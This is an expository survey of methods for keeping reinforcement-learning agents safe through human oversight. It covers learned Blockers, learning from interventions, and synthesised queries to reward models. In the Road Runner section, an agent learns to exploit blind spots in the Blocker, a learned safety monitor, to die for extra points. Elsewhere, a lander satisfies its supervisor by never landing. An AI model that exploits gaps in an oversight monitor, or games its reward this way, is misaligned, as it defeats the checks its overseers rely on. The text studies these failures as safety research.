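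A later study found that a Blocker can score well on a test and still let many catastrophes happen. In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) trained Blockers for Island Navigation, a small grid world where the catastrophe is stepping into water. After 1,000 steps of human oversight, a Blocker trained as in HIRL caught 96% of the dangerous moves in a held-out test. But when an ordinary agent trained with a Blocker, its catastrophes fell only from 188 to 157. In a simpler grid world with fires, they fell from 162 to 54.

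Prakash and colleagues deliberately stopped at 1,000 steps so that the Blockers would be imperfect. A Blocker trained on 2,000 steps caught every dangerous move in the held-out test, but a perfect test score doesn't guarantee safety. The researchers also trained a Blocker on the moves of an agent that planned ahead with a learned model of the world. It caught every dangerous move in the test after 1,000 steps, yet the agent trained with their combined method and a Blocker still ended up in the water 22 times.

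A held-out test set comes from the same period of oversight as the training data, but the Blocker has to work later, when the agent has changed and proposes different actions in different situations. Recent safety classifiers also face this distribution shift. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) tested a hazard-prediction network on the actions that trained agents actually took. The network classified a non-negligible share of the unsafe actions as safe.

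### The agent that profited from dying

In Road Runner, the player controls a bird chased by a coyote. The bird can survive the first level by running away. But because of a flaw in the game, an agent can raise its score by dying at the right moment. It then repeats part of the first level, where it scores more than on the second level, which takes a long time to master. Reinforcement learning agents often discover this trick, known as the Score Exploit.

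The Blocker was supposed to prevent the exploit, and for most of the run it did. Deaths were rare apart from a few spikes, and the agent's score fell during those, so they were ordinary misses and not the exploit. After 16 million frames, the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. Saunders and colleagues watched videos of the agent and saw that it had found a new version of the exploit. The bird ran along the top of the screen to the right corner and waited there for the coyote to kill it. The top of the screen looks different from the rest, which is presumably why the Blocker scored these moves as safe. In preliminary runs, agents had found similar gaps in an earlier Blocker.

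The agent did not need to know anything about the Blocker to do this. It tried moves at random, and when the Blocker failed to stop a fatal one, the extra points made the agent more likely to die in the same way again. The Blocker also decides when to penalise the agent, so a false negative meant that the fatal move was neither blocked nor penalised.

Suppose a Blocker misses one dangerous action in 1,000 on a held-out test. If the agent gains nothing from dying, it will propose a mix of dangerous actions, and about one in 1,000 will get through. But if the agent scores points from an action the Blocker misses, it will learn to repeat that action. Soon the Blocker will be missing nearly all the dangerous actions it receives, even though its score on the held-out test hasn't changed.

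The Pong experiments did not include this kind of pressure, because entering the forbidden zone earned nothing in the normal game. The agent would not have learned to return to a gap in the Blocker. The catastrophe-loving agent did try to enter the zone, but it could only do so by moving down across a line, and the Blocker had many examples of that. In Road Runner, the agent can meet the coyote in many ways, and the training data contained only some of them.

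The researchers cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame by correcting mistaken labels. The first Blocker had reduced deaths by a factor of only 2.5 compared with no oversight, so most of HIRL's success in this game came from twenty minutes of checking labels. One way the researchers found mistakes was to look for frames where the Blocker disagreed with the human label. That check takes little effort, and a developer could run it before the Blocker takes over from the person. But here the researchers corrected the labels only after the agent had died many times, and the corrected Blocker still failed to prevent some deaths.

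The evidence on the four conditions is uneven. The Pong and Space Invaders results support generalisation for dangers with a simple boundary, but Road Runner and the grid worlds count against relying on it for more varied dangers. Road Runner also shows that a Blocker can fail badly when its errors benefit the agent. The experiments assumed speed and local avoidability without testing them. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) argue that HIRL's way of replacing actions does not suit dangers that must be avoided earlier, so they have the Blocker check several simulated steps ahead.

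HIRL's small networks and Atari agents are now dated, but developers still use its basic arrangement. In *OSGuard* (2026), a language model checks each action that a computer-operating agent proposes and sends unsafe ones back with a written reason. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second agent learns when to take over from a robot that is still learning, and a person stands by as a backup.

Keeping a person available would have mattered in Road Runner, where the new danger appeared long after the overseers had left. Saunders and colleagues suggest several periods of human oversight, with the person returning as the agent's behaviour changes. In the 2020 interview, Saunders adds that if some situations come up only late in training, either the person must watch the whole time or the system must detect new situations and call the person back. Such a detector would also have to avoid false negatives,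 because if it had treated the top right corner as familiar, it would not have called anyone back.

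## The human time blocking takes, and what an agent learns from being stopped

In the Atari experiments, a person watched each game for about four and a half hours before the Blocker took over. Whether blocking can work for harder tasks depends partly on how long someone would have to watch. Saunders and colleagues estimate this by multiplying the time a person needs per label by the number of labels. The Blocker needs some number N of catastrophic examples. If only one observation in ρ is catastrophic, the person has to judge ρ × N observations to collect them. With t seconds per observation, the total time is

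C = t × ρ × N

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic (ρ = 166), and the Blocker needed 120 catastrophic examples (N = 120). This gives 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or 4.4 hours, of human time. N was unusually small because the forbidden zone was simple, and ρ was unusually small because the untrained agent often tried to enter it.

### Why a careful agent takes longer to oversee

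After about 200,000 frames, the Pong agent had learned to avoid the zone, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that was already this careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or 111 days of nonstop work (333 eight-hour working days). Even at about 0.1 seconds per observation, which Saunders and colleagues give as the human limit, the job would take two weeks of watching day and night.

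So the safer an agent is, the longer its overseer has to wait for each useful label. Saunders and colleagues say that even such a careful agent needs a Blocker, because it may have learned its caution in a similar environment, and nobody can be sure the caution will carry over to the new one.

Blocking also takes more human time when the danger is hard to reach. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a large set of rooms, and walking off a ledge can be fatal. Saunders and colleagues estimate that the algorithms of 2017 might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge, and that overseeing them would have taken a person at least a year. At the Pong overseer's speed, it would have taken two and a half years without sleep. In the three games they tested, every catastrophe could happen near the start. Having to watch until the Road Runner agent reached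 the second level would have increased the person's work by orders of magnitude.

### Ways to save the overseer's time

A Blocker that learns from fewer examples would reduce N. Saunders and colleagues suggest that overseers could help by explaining what made an action catastrophic, although that would make each label slower. Agents that learn faster would help in Montezuma's Revenge, where they would reach the ledges sooner. But in Pong they would stop trying to enter the forbidden zone sooner, which would leave overseers with few attempts to label.

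Another way is to have the agent seek out danger early, while the person is there to block it. The agent could explore aggressively at first or practise finding catastrophes in a simulator beforehand. If one Pong move in ten were catastrophic, the person would need only 16 minutes to collect 120 examples. The person has to block 120 attempts in any case, so seeking danger early gives them no more chances to miss one. The agent still has to be able to find the dangers, which is the slow part in Montezuma's Revenge.

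In Montezuma's Revenge, the overseer could also rest while the agent was in rooms the Blocker already knew, and return when it was about to enter a new one. If the task can wait, nobody needs to be on call, because the system can hold back any action that seems to lead somewhere unfamiliar until a person has judged it. This would work for a delivery robot that can wait at a doorway, but not for a car on a motorway. As in Road Runner, the system must not treat a new danger as a familiar situation. Plaut and colleagues prove guarantees for agents that ask for help, but these depend on assumptions about how knowledge carries over between situations.

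Saunders and colleagues also hope that an agent with a good model of its world could recognise some catastrophes without trying them, much as chemists avoid certain substances even if nobody has been exposed to them. Prakash and colleagues combined a learned model with a Blocker in their two grid worlds. Their agent first moved at random for 50 episodes while a network learned to predict the next state and the reward. For the next 150 episodes it used model predictive control, in which it simulated many random sequences of moves, took the first move of the best one, and planned again. An ordinary agent then learned from the successful runs and continued training for 1,000 episodes. A person blocked dangerous moves for at most the first 1,000 steps.

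| Agent | Catastrophes, grid with fires | Catastrophes, Island Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no Blocker | 162 | 188 |
| Ordinary, with Blocker | 54 | 157 |
| With learned model, no Blocker | 49 | 100 |
| With learned model and Blocker | 7 | 22 |

For the same amount of human time, adding the model cut catastrophes by a factor of seven or more in both worlds. But these agents could learn from the catastrophes they caused, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent can foresee a danger from safe experience alone.

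The Blocker was also more accurate when trained on the model-based agent's moves. Averaged over four amounts of training data from Island Navigation, it agreed with the human on 88% of test decisions, against 69% for a Blocker trained on an ordinary agent's moves. The gain came from stopping fewer safe moves. By Prakash and colleagues' figures, it caught slightly fewer of the dangerous moves on average, 98% against 98.5%, although they write that it caught more. They think the new Blocker did better because the model-based agent explored more randomly, which gave a better spread of examples. If so, this result supports varied early exploration more than it supports planning.

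### Learning only from being stopped

The Atari overseers stopped an agent only to prevent a catastrophe, and the agent learned everything else from the game's score. Many real tasks have no score. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) instead bases a robot's reward on human interventions. The step just before a person intervenes gets a reward of −1 and every other step gets 0, so the agent learns to act in ways that don't lead people to intervene.

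Their example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake at the last moment, but one that treats the intervention as a penalty can learn to avoid the situation, because reinforcement learning passes the penalty back to the earlier steps that led there. This could help with dangers that are not locally avoidable, which the Atari study left out. On average, RLIF did two to three times as well as the best methods that copy people's corrections. It doesn't need good corrections, but it does need people to intervene more often when the agent acts badly. In the simulations, a program played the human and usually intervened when the agent's action was worse than a reference action by a set margin.

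*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows that an agent can fail to learn its task when the supervisor intervenes for only one kind of mistake. The simulated supervisor stopped a lunar lander if it was descending too fast near the ground. Landing gently and staying in the air both avoid interventions, so both earn a total reward of 0, the highest possible, and the reward gives the agent no reason to land. The lander trained with RLIF learned to avoid the ground.

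This is another form of the staircase problem from comparisons, because several policies are equally good judged by the feedback alone. Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative a supervisor is by taking all the policies that lead to the fewest interventions and finding the largest difference in true reward between any two of them. The difference is zero if the supervisor stops every departure from the best action, since only the best policy remains, but a very wide range of policies remains if the supervisor stops only one bad action in one state. They also prove that no fixed rule for choosing among the remaining policies is right for every possible task.

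Their own method, RIFT, starts from a policy that already has some idea of the task, for example from copying demonstrations. It then maximises the sum over all steps of

−(chance of an intervention) − ω × (difference from the starting policy)

where ω is small (0.001 for the lander). Avoiding interventions comes first, and among the policies that manage it, RIFT prefers the one closest to the starting policy. Since the starting policy was trying to land, the new one lands too. In one set of tests RIFT succeeded 99% of the time and RLIF 62%. When the supervisor reacted 32 steps late, RIFT still succeeded 99% of the time, while RLIF fell to 1%.

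RIFT depends on the knowledge in its starting policy. When that policy had learned only from interventions, it succeeded about half the time, and RIFT did not improve it. More importantly for safety, RIFT's lander sometimes crashed when the supervisor's rule concerned only the horizontal direction, because hitting the ground had never caused an intervention. The supervisors were all programs with precise rules, so the study does not show how well RIFT would work with human supervisors.

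In RLIF, the interventions have to define the whole task. If they only prevent crashes, a lander that never lands counts as a success. Agents with a separate task reward, like those in the Atari games, have a reason to do more than avoid catastrophes.

### Why people step in

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the person's decision explicitly. Suppose a robot arm is moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a counter. A person is more likely to take over if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, and if they expect the robot to hit it. The effort of taking over also matters. In the model,

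P(person steps in) = Φ(value of the person's own action − expected value of the robot's action − c)

where c is the cost of the effort and Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability. Suppose c is 2. If the person's action would be better by 3 for the glass jar, the chance of stepping in is Φ(1), or 84%. If it would be better by only 1 for the plastic jar, the chance is Φ(−1), or 16%.

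Two networks learn from the record of when people stepped in. One learns what the person would do and becomes the robot's policy, while the other learns what the person expects the robot to do. This way the robot also learns from the times when nobody intervened. A real robot arm that had to push a block through a matching hole reached 80% success after four rounds of three attempts each. In a study with ten people, the model predicted interventions better than an ordinary classifier.

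Treating a lack of intervention as approval is risky when the danger is rare. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people can accurately predict what the robot will do, and they list this assumption as a limitation. People who have never seen the delivery robot turn towards the stairs will not expect it to, so they may step in too late.

Real people may also be responding to an agent's recent lack of progress rather than its current action. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three handling tasks, about 200,000 steps in all. The quality of the robot's current action was nearly the same whether or not people stepped in, but when they did, its recent progress had levelled off or gone backwards. Teegavarapu and colleagues then built a simulated human that usually intervenes after too little progress. Tests with it ranked six learning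 methods in the same order as tests with real people. It did better than the kind of simulated human used to test RLIF, which reacts to single bad actions.

The study is small and its tasks involved no danger, so it cannot show how people react when a robot is about to hurt someone. But other evidence also suggests that people often intervene because a robot is stuck. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices relied on clear signs such as the robot stopping or failing to make progress, and one participant gave the robot time to fix the problem itself. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) note in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* that, in their earlier work, people stepped in sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when a robot seemed more competent.

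The actions people take after taking over are also more reliable to learn from at some points in a task than at others. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, analysed 20 human demonstrations of hanging up a decorative knot. People picked up the knot in much the same way each time, but their actions varied widely where the task needed precision, so a robot that copied them there would copy their uncertainty. Zhao and colleagues therefore keep the robot close to human behaviour only where that behaviour is consistent.

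### When the label means "too slow"

If people mostly step in because a robot is stuck, a machine could do much of that work. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a system that estimates how close a robot is to finishing its task. When the estimate stalls or falls for several steps, the system takes over and steers the robot towards a promising situation stored from an earlier attempt. On five real tasks, people controlled 14.6% of steps, compared with 34.3% under a leading method that relies on people, and the success rate was 88% rather than 81%. A retest in *UniIntervene++* found no gain in success over the same method, but human control was still lower, at 19% compared with 54%.

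Deng and colleagues conclude that people who help train real robots spend their time mainly on dealing with slow, unproductive exploration, not catastrophic failure. They did not count how often people stepped in for each reason, but a system that reacts to stalled progress replaced more than half of the human control. That would be hard to explain if people had mostly taken over because of danger.

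This makes ordinary takeovers poor safety labels. Suppose people take over from a robot 100 times, 90 times because it is stuck and 10 times because it is about to do harm. A classifier could predict 90% of the takeovers and miss all 10 that were due to danger. Training on these labels can even penalise safe behaviour. If the delivery robot stops at the top of the stairs and an impatient person takes over, RLIF penalises the robot for stopping. The Atari labels avoided this problem because the overseers had agreed to block only catastrophes. A robot's operators could get a similar result by pressing one button for danger and another for everything else.

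Automating the routine help could also leave a cleaner set of human takeovers. With the newer system in *UniIntervene++*, people controlled 0.77% of steps, mostly early in training, when the robot might enter an unsafe state. But this leaves very few labels. People controlled roughly 170 of about 18,000 steps in the USB insertion task, and their share in towel folding rounded to zero.

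## Asking people about invented trajectories

An overseer who blocks dangerous actions has to wait for the agent to propose one, and the wait grows as the agent becomes more careful. Reddy and colleagues avoid the wait by making up the dangerous behaviour. Their method, reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation (ReQueST), generates hypothetical trajectories for a person to label, then trains a reward model on the labels before the agent starts work. The person can label a fall down the stairs without a robot having to fall, and has time to think because no agent is acting in the meantime.

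### How ReQueST works

ReQueST needs two learned models before it can ask anything. One generates starting states, and the other predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Both learn from recordings without rewards, such as random movements or an expert's safe demonstrations. Together they form a world model, which gives every trajectory τ a likelihood:

p(τ) = p(s₀) × p(s₁ given s₀ and a₀) × p(s₂ given s₁ and a₁) × …

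A strange starting point or an implausible change from one state to the next lowers a trajectory's likelihood, but a strange action does not, because the formula leaves out how likely the agent is to choose each action. A trajectory in which the delivery robot drives straight at the stairs can therefore score as well as one in which it turns away.

The method then repeats three steps:

1. The system searches for the trajectory that would be most useful to ask about.
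2. The person labels each step of it as good, neutral or unsafe.
3. The system retrains the reward model on all the labels so far.

The reward model is an ensemble of several neural networks trained for the same job. Each network gives a probability for each of the three labels, and the system averages these probabilities across the networks. Each label has a fixed reward, so the predicted reward of a step, R̂, is the average of those rewards weighted by the probabilities. For example, if the rewards are 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −100 for unsafe, a step with a 95% probability of being neutral and a 5% probability of being unsafe has a predicted reward of −5.

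The search in step 1 looks for the trajectory with the highest value of

J(τ) + λ × log p(τ)

J is the acquisition function, which scores how useful the question would be, and λ sets how much realism counts. The search starts from an initial trajectory and repeatedly adjusts its states and actions in whichever direction raises the total. Kazantzidis and colleagues object that this is slow and that the person must stay available while the system searches and retrains.

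When the person is satisfied with the reward model, the agent starts work using model predictive control. In their post about the method, *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, Leike and Reddy (2019) explain that a planning agent can use the dynamics model to predict that an action leads to an unsafe state.

### Four ways to look for a mistake

ReQueST uses four acquisition functions, each aimed at a different kind of error in the reward model.

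| What the search looks for | J(τ) | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Σ (1/m) Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄) | The networks have not settled on a label |
| High predicted reward | Σ R̂ | Bad behaviour scores well |
| Low predicted reward | −Σ R̂ | Harmless behaviour scores badly, or the labels include too little danger |
| Novelty | −(1/n) Σ exp(−d(τ, τ′)) | The networks are wrong about something unlike any labelled example |

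In the first three formulas, the outer sum runs over the steps of the trajectory, m is the number of networks, pᵢ is the set of label probabilities from network i, and p̄ is the average of the pᵢ. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are equal. In the last formula, the sum runs over the n trajectories the person has already labelled, and d is the distance between two trajectories.

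Disagreement is different from uncertainty. Suppose one network gives a step a 90% chance of being unsafe and another gives it 10%, with the rest on neutral. The average is 50%, and each network's divergence from it is 0.37. If both networks say 50%, the average is still 50% but the disagreement is zero. In the first case, a label would show which network is right. In the second, people may label the step differently on different days, and another label would teach the networks little.

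But networks trained on the same labels can all be wrong in the same way. If none of the labels covers a staircase, every network might treat it as ordinary floor, and a search for disagreement would miss it. The search for high reward would find the staircase if it were a shortcut to something good. That case matters most, because the agent will look for shortcuts too. If the staircase led nowhere in particular, only the search for novelty would be likely to find it.

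The novelty score is higher for trajectories farther from those already labelled. If only one trajectory has been labelled, an exact copy of it scores −1 and a trajectory at distance 3 scores −0.05. The score doesn't depend on danger, so many of the questions will be about unusual but harmless trajectories. In a large world, finding a particular hazard this way could take a very long time.

Leike and Reddy report that the usefulness of each kind of question depended on the task and on how many labels the system already had. They also describe videos of the questions that a fully trained reward model produced for a racing game. In the trajectory with the lowest predicted reward, the car drove off the road as fast as possible. In the one with the highest, it followed the road round a bend. In the trajectory found by searching for disagreement, the car went to the edge of the road and slowed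 down. A label for this near-unsafe state helps to fix the boundary between road and grass. In the most novel trajectory, the car stood still.

### Why ask about something unlikely

Reddy and colleagues use the trolley problem to explain why hypothetical questions are useful. A train is heading for several people, and the driver can divert it onto another track, where it will harm one person instead. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, will divert the train. A deontologist, who believes some actions are wrong whatever their results, may refuse. On ordinary days the two drivers behave the same way, so no amount of recorded driving will show which view a driver holds.

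Suppose a consequentialist would divert the train 95% of the time and a deontologist 5% of the time. If a driver answers "divert", the odds that the driver is a consequentialist increase 19-fold. Watching the driver make a thousand uneventful journeys would not change the odds, just as comparing corridors did not change the odds between the two staircase rewards.

A question about an unlikely situation is worth a person's time only if the answer affects what the agent does, either because it carries over to more common situations or because the rare event would be so harmful. Both can be true of catastrophes. A label on one fall may teach the robot about other drops, and even one real fall would be unacceptable.

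### Realistic or informative

The weight λ controls how far the search may depart from trajectories that are likely under the world model. Suppose the search can ask about either an ordinary corridor or a strange scene on a staircase. The corridor has a usefulness of 0.1 and a log-likelihood of −2, and the staircase has a usefulness of 1 and a log-likelihood of −20. With λ = 0, the search picks the staircase. With λ = 0.1, the corridor scores 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 and the staircase scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the search picks the corridor. The choice switches at λ = 0.05, where the two scores are equal.

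Leike and Reddy report that the best balance varied between tasks, probably because unrealistic trajectories do less harm in some tasks than in others. In a navigation task where a state is a pair of coordinates, every pair is a real place on the map. A person can correctly label each point in a trajectory that jumps from one side of the map to the other, even though no agent could follow it. With images, an unrealistic state may be a smear that is neither road nor grass. A shape halfway between a 4 and a 9 has no correct label, even though the networks' strong disagreement about it makes it look like a useful question to ask.

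λ is hard to set for rare dangers because log p(τ) is low for both rare events and impossible ones. If the recordings are all safe, a world model trained on them will usually give a fall a low likelihood, so a high λ will steer the questions away from falls. With a low λ, the person may see meaningless pictures.

People can often tell physically possible trajectories from impossible ones. In *RENEW* (2026), people compare imagined trajectories by physical plausibility, and their answers train the dynamics model itself. The method keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces a trajectory's return with its log-likelihood. In one example, a maze-solving agent's world model lets it teleport through walls, which a person can see is wrong without knowing the agent's goal. People could use the same kind of judgement to train a simulator in which robots can fall down stairs but can't pass through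 walls. This would help less with a chemical plant or a computer network, where most people have no such intuitions.

### Digits, a trap and a racetrack

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on three tasks, using programs that simulated users to supply the labels. On each task they compared it with methods adapted from earlier work, in which the simulated users labelled trajectories from random behaviour or from an agent pursuing the reward it had learned so far.

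In the simplest task, the state was an image of a handwritten digit and the action was a guess at which digit it was. The training environment lacked some of the digits that appeared in the test. ReQueST could generate its own images to ask about, and its reward model did better on the test than the other methods' reward models. The task involves no danger, but it has the same structure as the staircase problem.

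The navigation task does include a danger. An agent moves around a square with a goal region near the lower left corner and a trap near the upper right. During training it starts in the lower left corner, so it finds the goal almost at once and has no reason to go further. In the test it starts in the upper right corner, close to the trap. The earlier methods failed 75% of the time because they collected their labels near the goal and learned nothing about the trap. ReQueST had people label points all over the square, including points inside the trap. Its reward model learned to recognise all the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap.

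In the curves Leike and Reddy published, the crash rate fell from about 0.9 to nearly zero as the labels accumulated, while the success rate moved between about 0.6 and 0.8. So in a fifth or more of the tests, the agent avoided the trap but didn't reach the goal.

The third task was Car Racing, a top-down video game in which the car has to cover new stretches of road and stay off the grass. The world model worked with images. One network compressed each picture into a short list of numbers, and another predicted how those numbers would change. The agent trained with ReQueST reached a peak reward of nearly 1,700, while the agents trained with the other methods stayed below 1,000. This shows that the method can work with images, though only in a game with simple graphics and physics.

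### What the tests leave of the claim

Leike and Reddy say that ReQueST can train a reward model to detect unsafe states without visiting them. The reward model did this in the experiments, but the generator that made up the questions had a lot of help.

In the digit task, the generator had learned from images of all ten digits, including those that the training environment left out. The missing digits were new to the reward model but not to the generator. Some of ReQueST's advantage may have come from this wider supply of images rather than from how it chose questions.

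In the navigation task, a state was only a position, and movement worked the same way inside the trap as outside it, so the search could generate a question about any point on the map. The generator could put the agent in the trap without having learned anything about traps, because the information about the trap came from the simulated user, which had its location. Asking a useful question about a staircase is harder, because the generator has to produce a recognisable staircase and a plausible fall rather than just a pair of coordinates.

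Rahtz and colleagues point out that the dynamics models in these tests learned from recordings of random exploration, which could itself be unsafe. A car that steers at random will soon leave the road, so the Car Racing recordings almost certainly contained plenty of driving on grass. On a real road, random driving would cause the accidents that the method is meant to prevent. Leike and Reddy suggest that safe demonstrations could replace random exploration, but the 2019 experiments do not show how well a simulator trained only on safe demonstrations would portray danger.

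The simulated users made the tests easier too. A program that knows the true labels doesn't get tired, misread a blurred image or overlook the moment when a wheel touches the grass. It also returns a label for any scene, however strange, so the experiments may understate the cost of unrealistic questions. (Rahtz and colleagues later tried the method with real people in a 3D world.)

A reward model can learn about a danger that the agent has never met if the generator can already depict the danger and somebody recognises it. This answers part of the original dilemma, because people no longer have to stage a danger to label it. The world model, rather than the labels, now has to provide the coverage. This may be an improvement, since a single recording of how objects fall can help to simulate many different accidents. But a better acquisition function will not find kinds of accidents that the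 simulator cannot produce.

Even with a good simulator, ReQueST may not learn the right reward from the answers to its questions. *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues, 2022) tested it on arranging shapes. An agent watched one demonstration, such as a triangle moving to a place between a circle and a square, and had to work out which relationships mattered. The triangle might have to be to the right of the circle, or just close to it. On eight tasks with a simulated judge, ReQueST did not learn a reward that worked in a new layout, although it had the same kind of reward model as the paper's own method. On a ninth task, three people answered 30 questions for each method, and ReQueST again did much worse than the paper's method.

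The rival method starts from a specific guess, such as that the square is irrelevant. It then finds an arrangement that scores high if the guess is right but low under the current reward, and a person judges whether that arrangement is acceptable. This is similar to the trolley question, which separates two named possibilities. The method also generates extra training examples from each answer, for instance by rotating two shapes together when only the distance between them matters. These tasks involved no dangers, and the people who ran the comparison had designed the rival method. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a reward model will learn the right general rule from a few dozen well-chosen labels.

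### Comparing simulated plans

A person can also compare two invented trajectories instead of labelling one step by step. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) generates such pairs, but leaves tests with people and in dangerous settings to future work. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) add a mathematical guarantee in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, Sim-OPRL, is for settings such as intensive care, where an agent must learn from old records without experimenting.

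Sim-OPRL trains five models that predict what follows from each action and five reward models. For each reward model, it finds the policy that would be best in the simulator if that reward were correct. It runs these policies in the simulator and shows the person the two trajectories for which the reward models' predicted preferences differ most. The person therefore compares only plans that might be the best, whereas ReQueST also shows people terrible plans and merely unusual ones.

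The method is optimistic about rewards and pessimistic about the simulator. When it looks for promising plans, it subtracts points wherever the five dynamics models disagree about what happens next. After the last question, it chooses the policy with the highest total of

R̂ − λ_R × (disagreement about the reward) − λ_T × (disagreement about what happens next)

so that the agent also keeps away from places where its predictions are unreliable. In a small test world, the agent did worse when Pace and colleagues removed this caution, either from the questions or from the final policy.

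The same world shows why invented trajectories can be more useful than recorded ones. One of its five states carries a penalty, and every recorded trajectory passes through that state. When a person compares two recordings, the penalty counts against both and mostly cancels out. This is the reverse of the staircase problem, where no route included the penalty. A simulator can produce a trajectory that avoids the bad state, and a single comparison with a recorded route then reveals the penalty.

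The following table gives the average number of comparisons each approach needed to come within 20 points of the best possible policy on a 100-point scale. The recorded pairs come from the method of Shin and colleagues and were the pairs on which the reward models disagreed most. The last column is for a method that is allowed to act in the real environment.

| Task | Recorded pairs | Simulated pairs (Sim-OPRL) | Real environment |
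|---|---|---|---|
| Five-state world | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid with penalty squares | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Maze of four rooms | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Simulated running robot | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Simulated sepsis patients | 642 | 225 | 75 |

Simulated pairs needed fewer comparisons than recorded ones in every task. The gap between the last two columns comes partly from errors in the simulator, and it was largest for the patients, where the simulator had the most to learn.

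### What the guarantee covers

Pace and colleagues prove a limit on how far the learned policy's expected return can fall short of the best possible. In simplified form, with a probability that the user can set,

shortfall ≤ H × R_max × C × √(A / Nₒ) + 2κ × √(B / Nₚ)

H is the length of the task, R_max is the largest possible return, Nₒ is the number of recorded steps and Nₚ is the number of comparisons. C measures how badly the recordings cover the situations that the best policy would encounter. A and B depend mainly on how flexible the models are and how much certainty the user wants.

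The first term is the error due to the simulator, which more comparisons can't reduce. The second term halves when people answer four times as many questions. If the simulator accounts for a shortfall of 15 points and the target is 20, the second term can be at most 5 points. Better recordings that cut the simulator's share to 10 would let the second term be as large as 10, which takes only a quarter as many comparisons.

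The proof assumes that the models can represent the true reward and dynamics, that training finds the best fit, that returns are bounded, and that people answer as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. It also requires the recordings to cover what the best policy does. They do not have to cover disasters, which is an advantage for this problem. If careful deliveries include the best route, the guarantee can hold even if nobody has recorded a fall.

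The guarantee is much weaker for catastrophes because it covers only the average return. If a fall carries a penalty of 100 points, a shortfall of 1 point still allows a 1% chance of falling on each delivery.

Severe penalties also inflate κ, which measures how little an answer reveals when one option is far better than the other. For the Bradley-Terry formula,

κ = 2 + exp(R_max) + exp(−R_max)

κ is about 5 when returns span 1 point and about 22,000 when they span 10. When they span 100, as with the staircase penalty, κ is roughly 3 followed by 43 zeros, and the guarantee is too weak to be useful. This is because nearly everyone will choose the lift over a fall, whether the penalty for falling is 50 points or 100, so we can't tell from their answers which penalty is right. In practice the robot may not need the exact penalty to stay off the stairs, so this is more a weakness of the proof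 than a sign that the method will fail.

In all five tasks, the answers came from the true reward function, not from people. The sepsis simulator gives a reward of 1 if the patient survives and −1 if the patient dies. The agent learned from 10,000 simulated patients whose treatment was nearly optimal except for 10% random noise. With stays of up to 20 steps, the data could include up to 20,000 random treatment decisions. These records probably contain many deaths from bad treatment, so the test doesn't show what the agent would have learned from good doctors alone.

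The two methods would probably treat the delivery robot's unrecorded staircase differently. With a low enough λ, ReQueST might include the staircase in its queries and learn from the answers that it is dangerous. Sim-OPRL would tend to leave it out, because its dynamics models should make different predictions about what happens on the stairs. The same disagreement would keep the robot off the stairs at work, so it could be safe without having learned that they are dangerous. But five models trained on the same flat corridors might all predict that the floor simply continues. Sim-OPRL would then subtract nothing for disagreement, and the staircase would look like a short, well-understood route.

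## Whether a simulator learned from safe recordings can show danger

The 2019 tests of ReQueST left open whether a simulator can depict a danger that is missing from its recordings. Rahtz and colleagues came closer to an answer. In their tests, people made the recordings under instructions to stay safe, people also gave the judgements, and the simulator had to generate first-person video of a 3D world.

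### Apples near a cliff edge

The agent moves around a small arena, which it sees through a 96-by-72-pixel camera. Two apples lie in the open, and a third lies behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. The agent eats an apple by moving close to it. An episode ends after 900 steps (about 15 seconds) or as soon as the agent eats the apple behind the gate.

In one version, the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge. In the other, the agent must not touch the two red blocks that set an ordinary learning agent's reward. Each version comes in three sizes. The apples stay in the same area, so the danger is farther from the agent's path in a larger arena.

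The human work took 170 hours:

| Task | People | Output | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring the arena safely | 20 | about 15,000 recordings | 160 |
| Judging clips of random behaviour | 1 | 500 reward curves | 8 |
| Judging clips chosen by the system | 1 | 200 reward curves | 2 |

The explorers were told to avoid the danger but otherwise to go everywhere, including the edges, and to look at everything from many angles. They were also told to eat apples only some of the time. The simulator learned from recordings of their exploration.

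A contractor then watched clips generated by this simulator and drew a curve under each one to show how well the agent was doing at every moment. Each clip lasted less than a second, and its curve took about 90 seconds to draw. The contractor was to keep the curve at 0 when no apple was in view or the video was too blurred to make out, and to raise it towards 10 as the agent approached an apple. As soon as the agent came too close to the edge or a block, the curve had to drop straight to −10, even if an apple was nearby.

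The first 500 clips came from random actions. After training a reward model on those curves, the system searched for the 100 clips with the highest predicted reward and the 100 with the lowest, and the contractor judged these too. The agent then used model predictive control. It repeatedly compared 128 random 100-step plans by the total predicted reward of their frames and carried out the first 50 actions of the best one.

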